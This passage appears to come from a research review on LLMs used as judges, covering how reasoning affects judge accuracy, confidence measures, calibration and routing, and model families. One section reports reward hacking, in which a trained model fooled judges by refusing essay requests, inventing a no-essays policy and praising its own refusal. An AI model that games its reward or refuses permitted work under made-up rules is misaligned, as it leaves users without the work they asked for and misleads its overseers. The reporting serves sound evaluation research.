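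The SummEval differences are small enough to be partly due to chance, while the MT-Bench differences are probably too large for that, even with 80 conversations. Neither set of results compares fast verdicts with reasoned ones, because every judge had the same budget of 8,192 tokens and each reasoning model had extra training that its counterpart lacked.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when judges supply the reward for training other models on open-ended requests. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate its reasoning traces, which it produced at low, medium or high effort. Agreement with the gold-standard judge, corrected for chance, rose with the length of the reasoning.

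| Effort of the 8-billion-parameter judge | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The researchers then used the judges to train three small models. Models trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit the judges' weaknesses, which is known as reward hacking. Their scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Models trained with low-effort reasoning judges had the same problem, while medium effort gave better results and high effort gave the best. This seems to be strong evidence that reasoning at length helps judges assess subjective quality.

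But "best" here means best according to gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read the outputs of a model trained with a high-effort judge, they found that it had learned to deceive judges. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, invented a policy that forbids writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It did the same in every example they inspected, more than 100 in total. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, even though a refusal is useless to a person who wants an essay.

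Imitating the gold-standard judge seems to have mattered more than reasoning. Reasoning judges trained on its scores but not its reasoning traces led to the same reward hacking as the non-reasoning judges. A larger non-reasoning judge that used criteria written by gpt-oss-120b reached an agreement of 89.7, slightly above the high-effort judge, but models trained with it still learned to exploit it. The high-effort judge had apparently copied the gold-standard judge so closely that the same tricks worked on both. As with MT-Bench, longer reasoning brought a judge closer to another model, but not necessarily to what people want.

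## The judge's confidence before it reasons

In the SLMJury results, a judge's fast accuracy predicted the effect of reasoning better than the subject matter did. But measuring that accuracy requires labelled items and gives only an average over them. Initial confidence, the probability a judge gives its own verdict before it reasons, is available for each item and needs no label. If it predicts when reasoning will reduce accuracy, a developer could have the judge keep its confident fast verdicts and reason only about the other items.

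### Three measures of initial confidence

The most direct measure of a judge's confidence is the probability it assigns to the verdict token. Suppose a judge must answer A or B, and it gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens. Its confidence in A is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. This measure takes a single pass through the model, but these probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

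An experimenter who cannot see the probabilities can collect several fast verdicts on the same item and count how many agree. But at temperature zero, the judge picks the more likely letter almost every time, so agreement is close to 100% whether that letter had a probability of 55% or 99%. At a temperature of 1, agreement approaches the letter's probability, but only after many runs.

The experimenter can also ask the judge how sure it is. This works with any model, but the stated percentage is itself generated text, and models tend to pick high numbers. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of ten confidence levels. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two levels more than 80% of the time, though only about 72% of its answers were right.

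The measures can disagree on a single item. Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y, with X shown first, and gives X a probability of 80%. Ten repeats at temperature zero all favour X, so agreement is 100%. When asked to state its confidence as a percentage, the judge writes 95%. When the two answers are swapped, the judge gives Y a probability of 60%.

Such reversals are common. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, tested four recent Qwen models on decisions with a fixed list of options. Qwen3.5-27B's most probable option changed on 37.5% of these decisions when the researchers rotated the list. To correct for this, they take the geometric mean of each option's probability over the different orders and rescale the means to add up to 1. In the example, X gets √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.57 and Y gets √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.35, so the judge's confidence in X falls to 62% after rescaling.

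### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Confidence belongs to a single verdict, whereas accuracy is the share of right verdicts in a group. Calibration is how well the two match. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An experimenter sorts the N verdicts into bins by confidence, with n(b) verdicts in bin b, and calculates

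Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Confidence can have a low calibration error and still not help in choosing where to reason. A judge that reports 70% on every item and is right on 70% of them has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence cannot separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones. The AUROC measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

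Developers can often repair poor calibration with temperature scaling. They divide the model's raw scores by a constant T, chosen on labelled examples, before converting them into probabilities. Ding and colleagues fitted T = 1.68 to the fast answers of Qwen3.5-27B, which cut the model's calibration error from 11.5 to 2.4 percentage points. At that value, a raw confidence of 98% in one of two options becomes 91%. However, when there are only two options, scaling doesn't change how items rank by confidence.

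Initial confidence is also distinct from confidence after reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that a written explanation made GPT-4o's verdict probabilities much less spread out, so a judge can end up almost certain of a verdict it barely favoured at first. Some researchers infer confidence from the wording of the reasoning trace, a method that a later section covers.

### Why reasoning might hurt confident verdicts

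The argument assumes that initial confidence estimates the chance that the fast verdict is right. When that chance is high, reasoning can correct few errors but can overturn many correct verdicts. Reasoning should therefore do the most harm where initial confidence is high.

The break-even condition also applies to a single item. Let p be the probability that its fast verdict is right, and suppose the judge's confidence equals p. Let c and d now be the correction and degradation rates among items with the same confidence. Reasoning lowers the expected accuracy on the item when

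pd > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p / (1 − p) > c / d

For example, suppose that reasoning corrects 40% of wrong verdicts and makes 3% of right ones wrong. On 1,000 items judged with 95% confidence, it corrects 20 verdicts and makes about 29 wrong, a net loss of 9. On 1,000 items judged with 80% confidence, it corrects 80 and makes 24 wrong. The two effects cancel out at 93% confidence.

The example also shows why this kind of harm is hard to detect. At these rates, reasoning can lower accuracy by at most 3 points, even on items where the fast verdict is certain to be right, but it can raise accuracy by many times that on uncertain items.

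As with easy items, the argument assumes that d does not fall too quickly as confidence rises. The condition is about the net effect, so it does not imply that most degraded verdicts are confident. A judge that is almost evenly split between two answers may switch from the right one to the wrong one by chance.

### Confident verdicts that are wrong

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. They read the verdicts directly from each model's probabilities, with no written reasoning, and averaged over both answer orders. Only 45.6% matched the human labels. A judge choosing between two answers must give its choice a probability of at least 50%, so these judges were overconfident on average.

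The same judges reached a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part of LLMBar. A developer who tuned a confidence threshold on the easy pairs could therefore skip reasoning on many adversarial pairs where the judge's verdict is wrong. In the worked example, if verdicts with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 85% of the time, reasoning about them raises accuracy by 3.5 points instead of lowering it by 0.9.

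Calibration also depends on how a system uses the judge's ratings. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, had a 9-billion-parameter judge rate candidate responses. Of the responses it rated 80–90% likely to be right, 92% were right. The researchers then kept only the highest-rated of 32 candidates for each problem. Of the chosen responses rated 80–90%, 78% were right, because picking the highest rating favours responses that the judge has overrated. A developer who uses a judge to choose among many answers therefore has to check its calibration on the chosen ones.

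### Confident verdicts that reasoning leaves alone

High confidence may also mean that reasoning rarely changes the verdict. Suppose that verdicts given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and that reasoning corrects 5% of the wrong ones and turns 0.2% of the right ones wrong. On 1,000 items, it would correct two or three verdicts and spoil about two. Nearly all the reasoning would be wasted, but it would not measurably reduce accuracy.

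An experiment can test whether reasoning harms confident verdicts or just doesn't improve them. The judge reasons only when its initial confidence is below a threshold, which is raised in steps from never reasoning to always reasoning. If reasoning harms confident verdicts, overall accuracy should rise at first, then fall as the threshold rises to include the most confident items. If reasoning doesn't change their accuracy, overall accuracy should level off instead.

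### ThinkJev's accuracy curve

Ding and colleagues at the software company Fujian Bosssoft ran this experiment on 8,359 decisions. These included routine tasks such as sorting customer queries, questions from public reasoning benchmarks, and multi-step problems mostly generated by the researchers' own software. The model gave both its fast and its reasoned answers as probabilities over the option letters, writing up to 4,096 tokens before the reasoned one. The researchers set the thresholds using separate labelled examples.

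The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the effect of reasoning on the decisions that each row adds to the rows above it.

| Share of decisions reasoned about, least confident first | Accuracy | Effect of reasoning on the added decisions, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | |
| 53.6% | 80.5% | +30 |
| 62.4% | 81.6% | +12 |
| 89.5% | 82.7% | +4 |
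| All | 82.7% | 0 |

Here, the judge's initial confidence is a good predictor of how much reasoning helps. Reasoning added about 30 points on the less confident half of the decisions and nothing on the most confident tenth. Rounding could hide a gain or loss of up to about a point in that tenth, so reasoning may do slight harm there, but it seems more likely to just waste compute. Still, none of the confidence thresholds for deciding when to reason beat reasoning on every decision.

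Reasoning corrected 1,971 answers and degraded 260, compared with a single fast reading in one option order, which was 62.2% accurate. It therefore corrected about 62% of the wrong answers (c) and degraded about 5% of the right ones (d). A perfect router, which reasoned only where reasoning would correct the answer, would have reached 85.8% accuracy, 3.1 points more than always reasoning. That gap comes from the 260 degraded answers, and the confidence threshold recovered none of it on balance. Some of the 260 are probably noise, because each decision had only one reasoned answer.

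Routine decisions came closest to net harm, with 183 answers corrected and 99 degraded. Reasoning corrected about 31% of wrong fast answers (c) and degraded about 5% of right ones (d), so it breaks even when fast answers are 86–87% accurate. Yet on one set of 358 routine queries, reasoning raised accuracy from 95.5% to 97.5%, a gain of only about seven answers, where the average rates would have predicted a loss. Assuming constant rates therefore overestimates the harm reasoning does to confident verdicts here.

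The same confidence threshold also had different effects on different tasks. With a threshold close to the one in the table's third row, the model kept its fast answer on about 60% of routine decisions and 23% of multi-step ones. On the decisions where it skipped reasoning, its accuracy was lower than with reasoning by about 0.2 points for routine tasks and 11 points for multi-step ones. Many confident fast answers to multi-step problems were wrong, and reasoning could correct them.

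Low confidence did not guarantee a benefit from reasoning either. The model reasoned about nearly 98% of the chess puzzles, but its accuracy on them rose only from 40.4% to 45.8%. Ding and colleagues conclude that confidence predicts where the fast answer is wrong better than it predicts where reasoning will help. Their goal was to stay within 1.5 points of always reasoning while reasoning about at most half the decisions, but all four models reasoned too often to meet it.

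The probability a model assigned to the answer that it could decide at a glance was a better guide for three of the four models. The Qwen3 judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free* nearly always answered that they needed to reason, which made their answers useless for routing. The probability of an answer can still vary between items when the written answer is always the same.

Few of these tasks involve judging another model's answer. The closest are in a separate test, JevBench, whose 231 public items include checks of policy compliance and ratings of adequacy. Across the whole test, Qwen3.5-27B got 207 items right with fast answers, 224 when it reasoned only if its confidence was below the threshold, and 226 when it always reasoned. Again, there was no sign that accuracy peaked before the model reasoned on every item.

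### StartLux-Decision's accuracy curve

Zhuang and colleagues trained their own models for such decisions. The reasoning versions, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, keep their fast verdict if they give it a probability of at least 90%. Otherwise, they write a reasoning trace and combine the fast and reasoned probabilities, with a 75% weight on the reasoned ones. The researchers tested different thresholds on 2,986 examples held out from training, ranging from one where the models never reason to one where they always do.

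The 9-billion-parameter model was 79.4% accurate without reasoning. At the 90% threshold, it gained 1.0 point and used an average of 596 reasoning tokens per example, compared with 868 when it always reasoned. The largest model's accuracy rose from 77.0% without reasoning to 79.5% at the threshold. For both models, the additional reasoning beyond the threshold neither raised nor lowered accuracy.

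Combining the fast and reasoned probabilities may have hidden some harm from reasoning. If a model gives its fast verdict a probability of 95%, reasoning changes the final verdict only if it gives the other answer more than 65%. In all three models, the reasoned probabilities alone were 0.2 to 0.4 points less accurate than the combination. That difference is only about six to eleven examples, but it would fit the idea that reasoning sometimes discards useful information in the fast verdict.

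Zhuang and colleagues also tested the models on DecisionPivot, their own benchmark of 7,800 generated problems whose answers a program can verify. On the 61% of problems where the largest model's initial confidence was below 90%, reasoning corrected 1,783 wrong verdicts and made 94 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 57% to 93%. At those rates, reasoning breaks even when the fast verdicts are about 96% accurate, which is how accurate they were on the remaining 39% of problems. If the same rates held for those confident verdicts, reasoning would barely change their overall accuracy.

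In one comparison on DecisionPivot, reasoning does appear to reduce accuracy, but a difference in training could explain the whole loss. The benchmark groups most of its problems into pairs that differ in one decisive detail, and a model must get both problems right to solve a pair. The largest model that never reasons solved 100% of the pairs about applying a policy and 98% of those about changed clauses, while the reasoning version of the same size solved 86% and 81%. The two models were trained separately, and even with its reasoning switched off, the reasoning version solved only 48.0% of pairs overall, against 75.4% for the model that never reasons.

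The training data for these models include safety judgments and preferences between answers, so some of the held-out examples resemble a judge's work. DecisionPivot includes checks on whether a tool call is valid or a goal has been reached. Neither result is reported separately for comparisons of two model-written answers, where extra reasoning could still lower accuracy overall.

An earlier experiment that monitored confidence during reasoning found a small sign that extra reasoning can reduce accuracy. In *Think or Not?* (2025), researchers from Renmin University and Tencent stopped a model once its probabilities were concentrated on few enough answers. Compared with letting the reasoning model QwQ-32B finish its reasoning, this raised average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks by 1.10% and halved the number of tokens. However, a gain this small could depend on how strict the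 stopping rule is, which is adjustable. The experiment also tested the model on answering questions rather than judging answers.

### Confident errors that judges share

If reasoning rarely corrects confident errors, the correction rate c is low at high confidence, and even a small degradation rate could cause net harm. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides indirect evidence on this from real judging tasks. The researchers tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities over a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. Three ordinary judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoned before judging the same material, which included essays, dialogues and chatbot replies.

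In each of seven datasets with graded scales, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts. The reasoning judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's error. To estimate how much agreement to expect by chance, the researchers counted how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and human label. The expected rate was 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the judges repeated 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

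More reasoning did not help the judges avoid Jev's confident errors. At high effort, they repeated 97.2% of those errors, and more expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8%.

A reasoning judge would have corrected at most 4% of Jev's errors in these cases. With c at 4% and a confidence of 95%, reasoning lowers accuracy overall if it turns more than about 0.2% of right verdicts into wrong ones. But the judges also seldom overturned Jev's right verdicts when Jev was confident. The best arrangement kept Jev's confident verdicts and passed the rest to another judge. Among the kept verdicts, Jev was right and the other judge wrong on at most 14 in each graded dataset. Keeping Jev's confident verdicts therefore saved money but had little effect on accuracy. Across all nine datasets, such arrangements with one of the three ordinary judges never beat the best single judge by more than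 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

These comparisons involve different models, and no ordinary judge in the study ran without reasoning, so they cannot show how reasoning changes one judge's verdict. On student essays, for example, the Decider matched the human score 47.1% of the time and Gemini only 29.8%. Passing essays to Gemini would have lowered accuracy, but that drop would not have shown the effect of reasoning.

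Many of the "errors" may not be errors. In six of the seven datasets, several people rated each case, and they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. When raters disagree, their rounded average can be a poor guide to the right verdict, and several judges that agree on a different verdict may be right.

Confidence was also a weaker signal on these judging tasks than on Ding and colleagues' decisions, where the AUROC for Qwen3.5-27B was 0.80. On six of the graded datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.70 for Jev and from 0.60 to 0.78 for the Decider. On the student essays, both were close to 0.5, so their confidence gave almost no information about which verdicts were wrong.

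### Whether reasoning improves calibration

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that longer reasoning makes models overconfident. This seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues (2025), who report that reasoning improves calibration.

Lacombe and colleagues gave models statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked how much confidence the experts had assigned to each, on a four-level scale from low to very high. The models were therefore predicting the experts' confidence, not reporting confidence in their own answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers varied the cap on reasoning from zero to 24,576 tokens. The model's overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as the cap rose from zero to 384 tokens.

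Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small amount of reasoning, fell to 35.7% at a cap of 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. There were only 300 statements, so the drop from 41.7% to 35.7% amounts to 18 answers. A second test used 1,053 substances and exposures that cancer experts had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Introducing reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%, or by nearly 50 answers. Assigning a level on a scale resembles a judge's scoring, so this is some evidence that reasoning can harm graded verdicts. But the experts' classifications depend on published evidence that a model may not remember, and reasoning cannot supply it.

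Yoon and colleagues asked six reasoning models, and similar models that do not reason at length, how confident they were in their own answers to six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The published results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical throughout, probably because of a copying error, so six of the comparisons are doubtful.

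An experiment on a single model avoids that problem and any difference in training. The researchers gave trivia questions to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and compared its stated confidence when it reasoned and when its reasoning was cut off.

| Reasoning kept | Accuracy | Calibration error, points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 15.0 | 0.69 |
| Only the steps leading to the final answer | 73.1% | 16.1 | 0.73 |
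| All | 72.7% | 4.2 | 0.78 |

Calibration improved only when the trace included the alternatives that the model considered and rejected. When the trace contained only arguments for the final answer, the model was as overconfident as it was without reasoning. Forcing the model to continue reasoning after it had finished did not reliably improve calibration further, which agrees with Lacombe and colleagues that more reasoning is not always better.

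Experiments on newer models suggest that the measure of confidence also matters. In Ding and colleagues' 2026 tests, raw token probabilities became more overconfident the longer the model reasoned. The scaling constant T needed to correct them rose from 1.61 with no reasoning to 4.07 after the full trace for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 1.68 to 5.31 for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. With a separate T for each length of reasoning, the older model's calibration error stayed between 1.7 and 3.6 points, but the newer model's still doubled, from 2.9 to 5.8 points. Zhuang and colleagues also found some overconfidence after reasoning, with raw errors between 2.8 and 8.1 points in their three models.

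The results from Yoon and colleagues that matter for deciding whether to reason at all are those without reasoning. In these, the stated confidence percentages were off by 15 points on average and ranked right and wrong answers poorly. A better basis for a threshold is the probabilities of the verdict tokens, scaled on labelled examples from the same task and averaged over different orders of the options.

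## Differences between model families and sizes

A judge's model family is easier to find out than its initial confidence, because the model's name shows it. But two families usually differ in several ways at once, including size (in billions of parameters), general training (the texts and exercises their developers used) and how the models come to reason. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3 models write out their reasoning only if the prompt asks for it, Qwen3 has a thinking mode that users can turn on or off, and Phi-4-Reasoning always reasons. Some judges also give better fast verdicts than others, which leaves fewer errors for reasoning to correct.

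Larger or newer judges are not always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared Qwen3 judges with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. On the answer pairs in LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to 61.7% with the 4-billion-parameter judge, but only to 67.8% with the largest. On PandaLM, another set of answer pairs, the largest judge was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). Four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model showed no reliable improvement from one to the next. The study did not vary reasoning, so it cannot show which of these judges would be less accurate with it.

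### Thirteen judges with and without reasoning

In the broadest comparison, the SLMJury study, Laddha and colleagues had 13 judges mark answers both ways while seeing the reference answer. The overall accuracies weight each benchmark by its number of questions. The last column, calculated from the published results, weights all eight benchmarks equally.

| Judge | Fast accuracy | Reasoned accuracy | Change, points | Change with equal weights, points |
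|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.15% | 65.53% | +22.38 | +25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.76% | 81.77% | +2.01 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | −3.09 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.92% | 79.91% | +5.99 | +8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.65% | 76.89% | −0.76 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% | +9.17 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% | +8.45 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% | +1.85 | +2.2 |
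| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | +0.25 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.96% | 87.43% | −1.53 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | −1.58 | −0.7 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 88.22% | 87.61% | −0.61 | −0.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.55% | 87.17% | −2.38 | −1.2 |

Llama-3.2-1B gained the most because its fast verdicts were worse than guessing. On GSM8K they were 31.5% accurate, while marking every answer correct would have scored 89%. Reasoning raised its accuracy to 74.9%, still below that baseline. Unreadable verdicts account for only about one point of its overall gain. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B was the only one of the 13 models that reasoning made less accurate on all eight benchmarks.

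In Qwen3, the accuracy gain from reasoning shrinks with each increase in model size and becomes a loss between 4 and 8 billion parameters. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the accuracy of reasoned verdicts stays between 86% and 88%, while fast verdicts keep improving and eventually become more accurate.

That crossing point depends on the test as well as the model's size. Qwen3-4B's 0.25-point gain became a loss of 0.3 to 1.9 points when the researchers gave it any of the six characters described earlier, such as a strict reviewer. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, the judges had no reference answer, and reasoning made even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge more accurate overall.

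### How much fast accuracy explains

Across the 13 judges, fast accuracy and the change in accuracy from reasoning have a correlation of −0.95, so fast accuracy accounts for about 90% of the variation in that change. Without Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation is −0.83 and that share falls to about 70%. Some of the correlation is automatic, because the change is the reasoned accuracy minus the fast accuracy.

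A cut-off at 85% fast accuracy correctly predicts whether a judge gains or loses accuracy from extra reasoning in 11 of the 13 cases. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. When the benchmarks are weighted equally, all eight judges with fast accuracy below 86% gain and all five above 88% lose. Qwen2.5-3B therefore shows a small overall loss because GSM-Plus, the set of altered school problems, makes up a large share of the total.

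On the published totals, a cut-off based on size separates the judges that gain accuracy from those that lose it just as well as one based on fast accuracy. All four judges with at least 8 billion parameters lose accuracy, while seven of the nine smaller ones gain. Larger judges tend to have better fast verdicts, so it is hard to tell from the full table which factor explains the pattern. The two are easier to separate among judges of about the same size. Qwen2.5-7B, with a fast accuracy of 77%, gained 9.2 points, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, at 87% and 89%, lost 3.1 and 1.5 points.

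The experiment with characters also shows that the effect of reasoning can change within a single model. When Llama-3.1-8B played a lenient teacher, its fast accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while its reasoned accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 81.3%. Reasoning therefore went from lowering accuracy by 3.1 points to raising it by 4.7. Model family and size cannot explain this change, because the judge's parameters and training stayed the same.

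Phi-4-mini's results show that the quality of the reasoning matters too. With the strict character, its fast accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.9%, while its reasoned accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7%. The loss from reasoning therefore grew from 0.6 points to 11.2. According to Laddha and colleagues, the strict instructions made the judge second-guess correct answers.

### Qwen2.5 as a test case

Overall fast accuracy does not by itself determine the effect of reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B differ by only 0.2 points in fast accuracy, but the effect of reasoning on their accuracy differs by almost ten points. The averages for each domain show where this difference comes from.

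| Domain | 3B, fast | 3B, reasoned | 7B, fast | 7B, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.5% | 86.0% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| Science | 68.8% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 85.4% |
| General reasoning | 58.6% | 66.5% | 58.7% | 80.5% |

Reasoning lowered both judges' accuracy in the domains where their fast verdicts were good and raised it where they were poor. Fast accuracy therefore predicts whether reasoning helps or hurts, but not how much. In the general reasoning domain, the two judges had nearly identical fast accuracy, but the larger one gained almost three times as much as the smaller one.

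The break-even formula implies that in mathematics, reasoning turned at least 9% of the smaller judge's correct fast verdicts into wrong ones, compared with at least 1.6% for the larger judge. On general reasoning, extra reasoning must have corrected at least 19% of the smaller judge's wrong verdicts and at least 53% of the larger judge's. The larger judge seems to be better at reasoning. Its size is a plausible cause because the two models belong to the same generation of the same family, but two models are weak evidence for a general rule about size.

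Laddha and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on training. Qwen2.5-7B's fast verdicts were 37 points more accurate on mathematics than on general reasoning, and the researchers suggest that its developers trained it heavily on mathematics, though they acknowledge that other differences in training or design could contribute. Reasoning narrowed the gap to 14 points, so the judge evidently had much of the ability it needed for the general tasks but did not apply it in a ten-token verdict.

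The science results suggest the same thing. Fast accuracy there fell from 75% to 69% to 60% as the Qwen2.5 judges got larger, which is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge. These judges may have been bad at matching the letter in the reference to a student's answer without writing anything down.

### Models that always reason

Three of the 16 SLMJury judges have no fast verdict to compare. Phi-4-Reasoning, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Phi-4-mini-Reasoning start every response with a reasoning trace, so they hit a ten-token limit before reaching a verdict. They also need some randomness in their output to reason properly, and the study's fast verdicts used none. An experimenter could insert an empty trace to make these models answer at once, but their training may not have covered that format, and a bad verdict might reflect the unfamiliarity.

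Comparing a specially trained reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same family mixes the effect of reasoning with that of the extra training. Phi-4-Reasoning was 88.2% accurate, 1.3 points below Phi-4 when it judged without reasoning. Phi-4 lost 2.4 points when it reasoned, so Phi-4-Reasoning was the better reasoning judge, and comparing the two models understates how much reasoning harmed Phi-4's accuracy.

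Among the smaller models, by contrast, the extra training lowered accuracy. Phi-4-mini-Reasoning was 83.3% accurate, compared with 87.6% for Phi-4-mini when it reasoned, and it trailed by 12 points on the MATH benchmark. Both models wrote out their reasoning, so the gap comes from the training, which the researchers did not study separately.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini

The same difficulty affects the best-known comparison between two families of reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) used models from DeepSeek and OpenAI to judge translations and news summaries, and correlated their scores with human ones. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons, and its counterpart is DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek built it from. OpenAI's o3-mini also always reasons, but its effort can be set to low, medium or high.

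| Judge | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English | Summaries, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.490 | 0.394 | 0.512 | 0.399 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.364 | 0.398 | 0.441 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.410 | 0.435 | 0.487 | 0.346 |
| o3-mini, low | 0.471 | 0.413 | 0.491 | 0.335 |
| o3-mini, medium | 0.517 | 0.404 | 0.505 | 0.333 |
| o3-mini, high | 0.577 | 0.421 | 0.568 | 0.337 |

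DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people less than DeepSeek-V3 did on two of the three language pairs and on the summaries. Higher reasoning effort clearly helped o3-mini on the same two language pairs but made no difference on the summaries.

These results are compatible because the o3-mini figures show how more reasoning affects one model, while the DeepSeek figures compare two models. R1 has no effort setting, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its reasoning from that of its training. In all nine translation comparisons, three smaller models that learned to reason from R1's outputs also agreed with people less than their ordinary counterparts did. Lower agreement in every pair suggests that R1's kind of training suits this work poorly. Larionov and colleagues suggest that R1 had too little multilingual training or no training in evaluation, but they did not test either idea.

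The comparison of o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini is weaker still. The researchers assumed that the two were equivalent, since OpenAI has not published their sizes.

R1's one large advantage over V3 was in judging whether summaries were consistent with the article, where its correlation with the human scores was 0.565, against 0.331 for V3. On the same task, Phi-4-Reasoning did worse than Phi-4. Among the models trained on R1's outputs, the one built on Qwen2.5 judged consistency better than its counterpart, while the two built on Llama did worse than theirs. The effect of reasoning evidently depends on the combination of task and model family, so a result for one reasoning model may not hold for another, even on the same summaries.

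### Family-specific errors in longer reasoning

Model families may also fail in different ways. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. None of these tasks involves judging another model's answer, so the results can suggest how a judge might fail but not how often.

In one task, models had to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its traces got longer and it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier when the researchers set its reasoning effort. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only when the researchers didn't set how long it reasoned. In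 that set-up, confusion may cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answer.

o3 had more trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question mentioned the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

Judges could plausibly make both kinds of error. A judge reads long answers full of material irrelevant to the verdict, and it may recognise a familiar problem without noticing that a number has changed. That oversight could explain the losses on GSM-Plus, but nobody has examined the judges' traces for it.

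Gema and colleagues also found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. When predicting students' grades, several models gave too much weight to sleep and stress after longer reasoning. Adding examples with the correct grades to the prompt largely fixed this. A model family's weakness may therefore depend on the prompt as much as its score does.

### Judges built on newer frontier models

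Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, or from larger models that developers have since replaced. Several studies from 2026 vary reasoning effort in newer models. They find that the effect differs between models, but they use different tasks, and few test a judge with no reasoning at all.

The clearest comparisons between reasoning and no reasoning involve OpenAI's models. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured agreement with the correct scores using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.701 without reasoning to 0.760 at low effort and improved little at higher effort. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano did worse at low effort than without reasoning, then recovered at medium and high effort. In SLMJury, by contrast, the smallest judges gained the most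 from reasoning.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found a similar dip in judges that assess how well AI agents operate a computer. GPT-5.6 models usually did better at higher effort, but sometimes did better with no reasoning than with low effort. The paper suggests that a tight limit may cut the reasoning short before it becomes useful. However, the two larger models, Sol and Terra, generally became less accurate with more reasoning when they judged whether a step towards the agent's goal was feasible, apparently because they became too optimistic.

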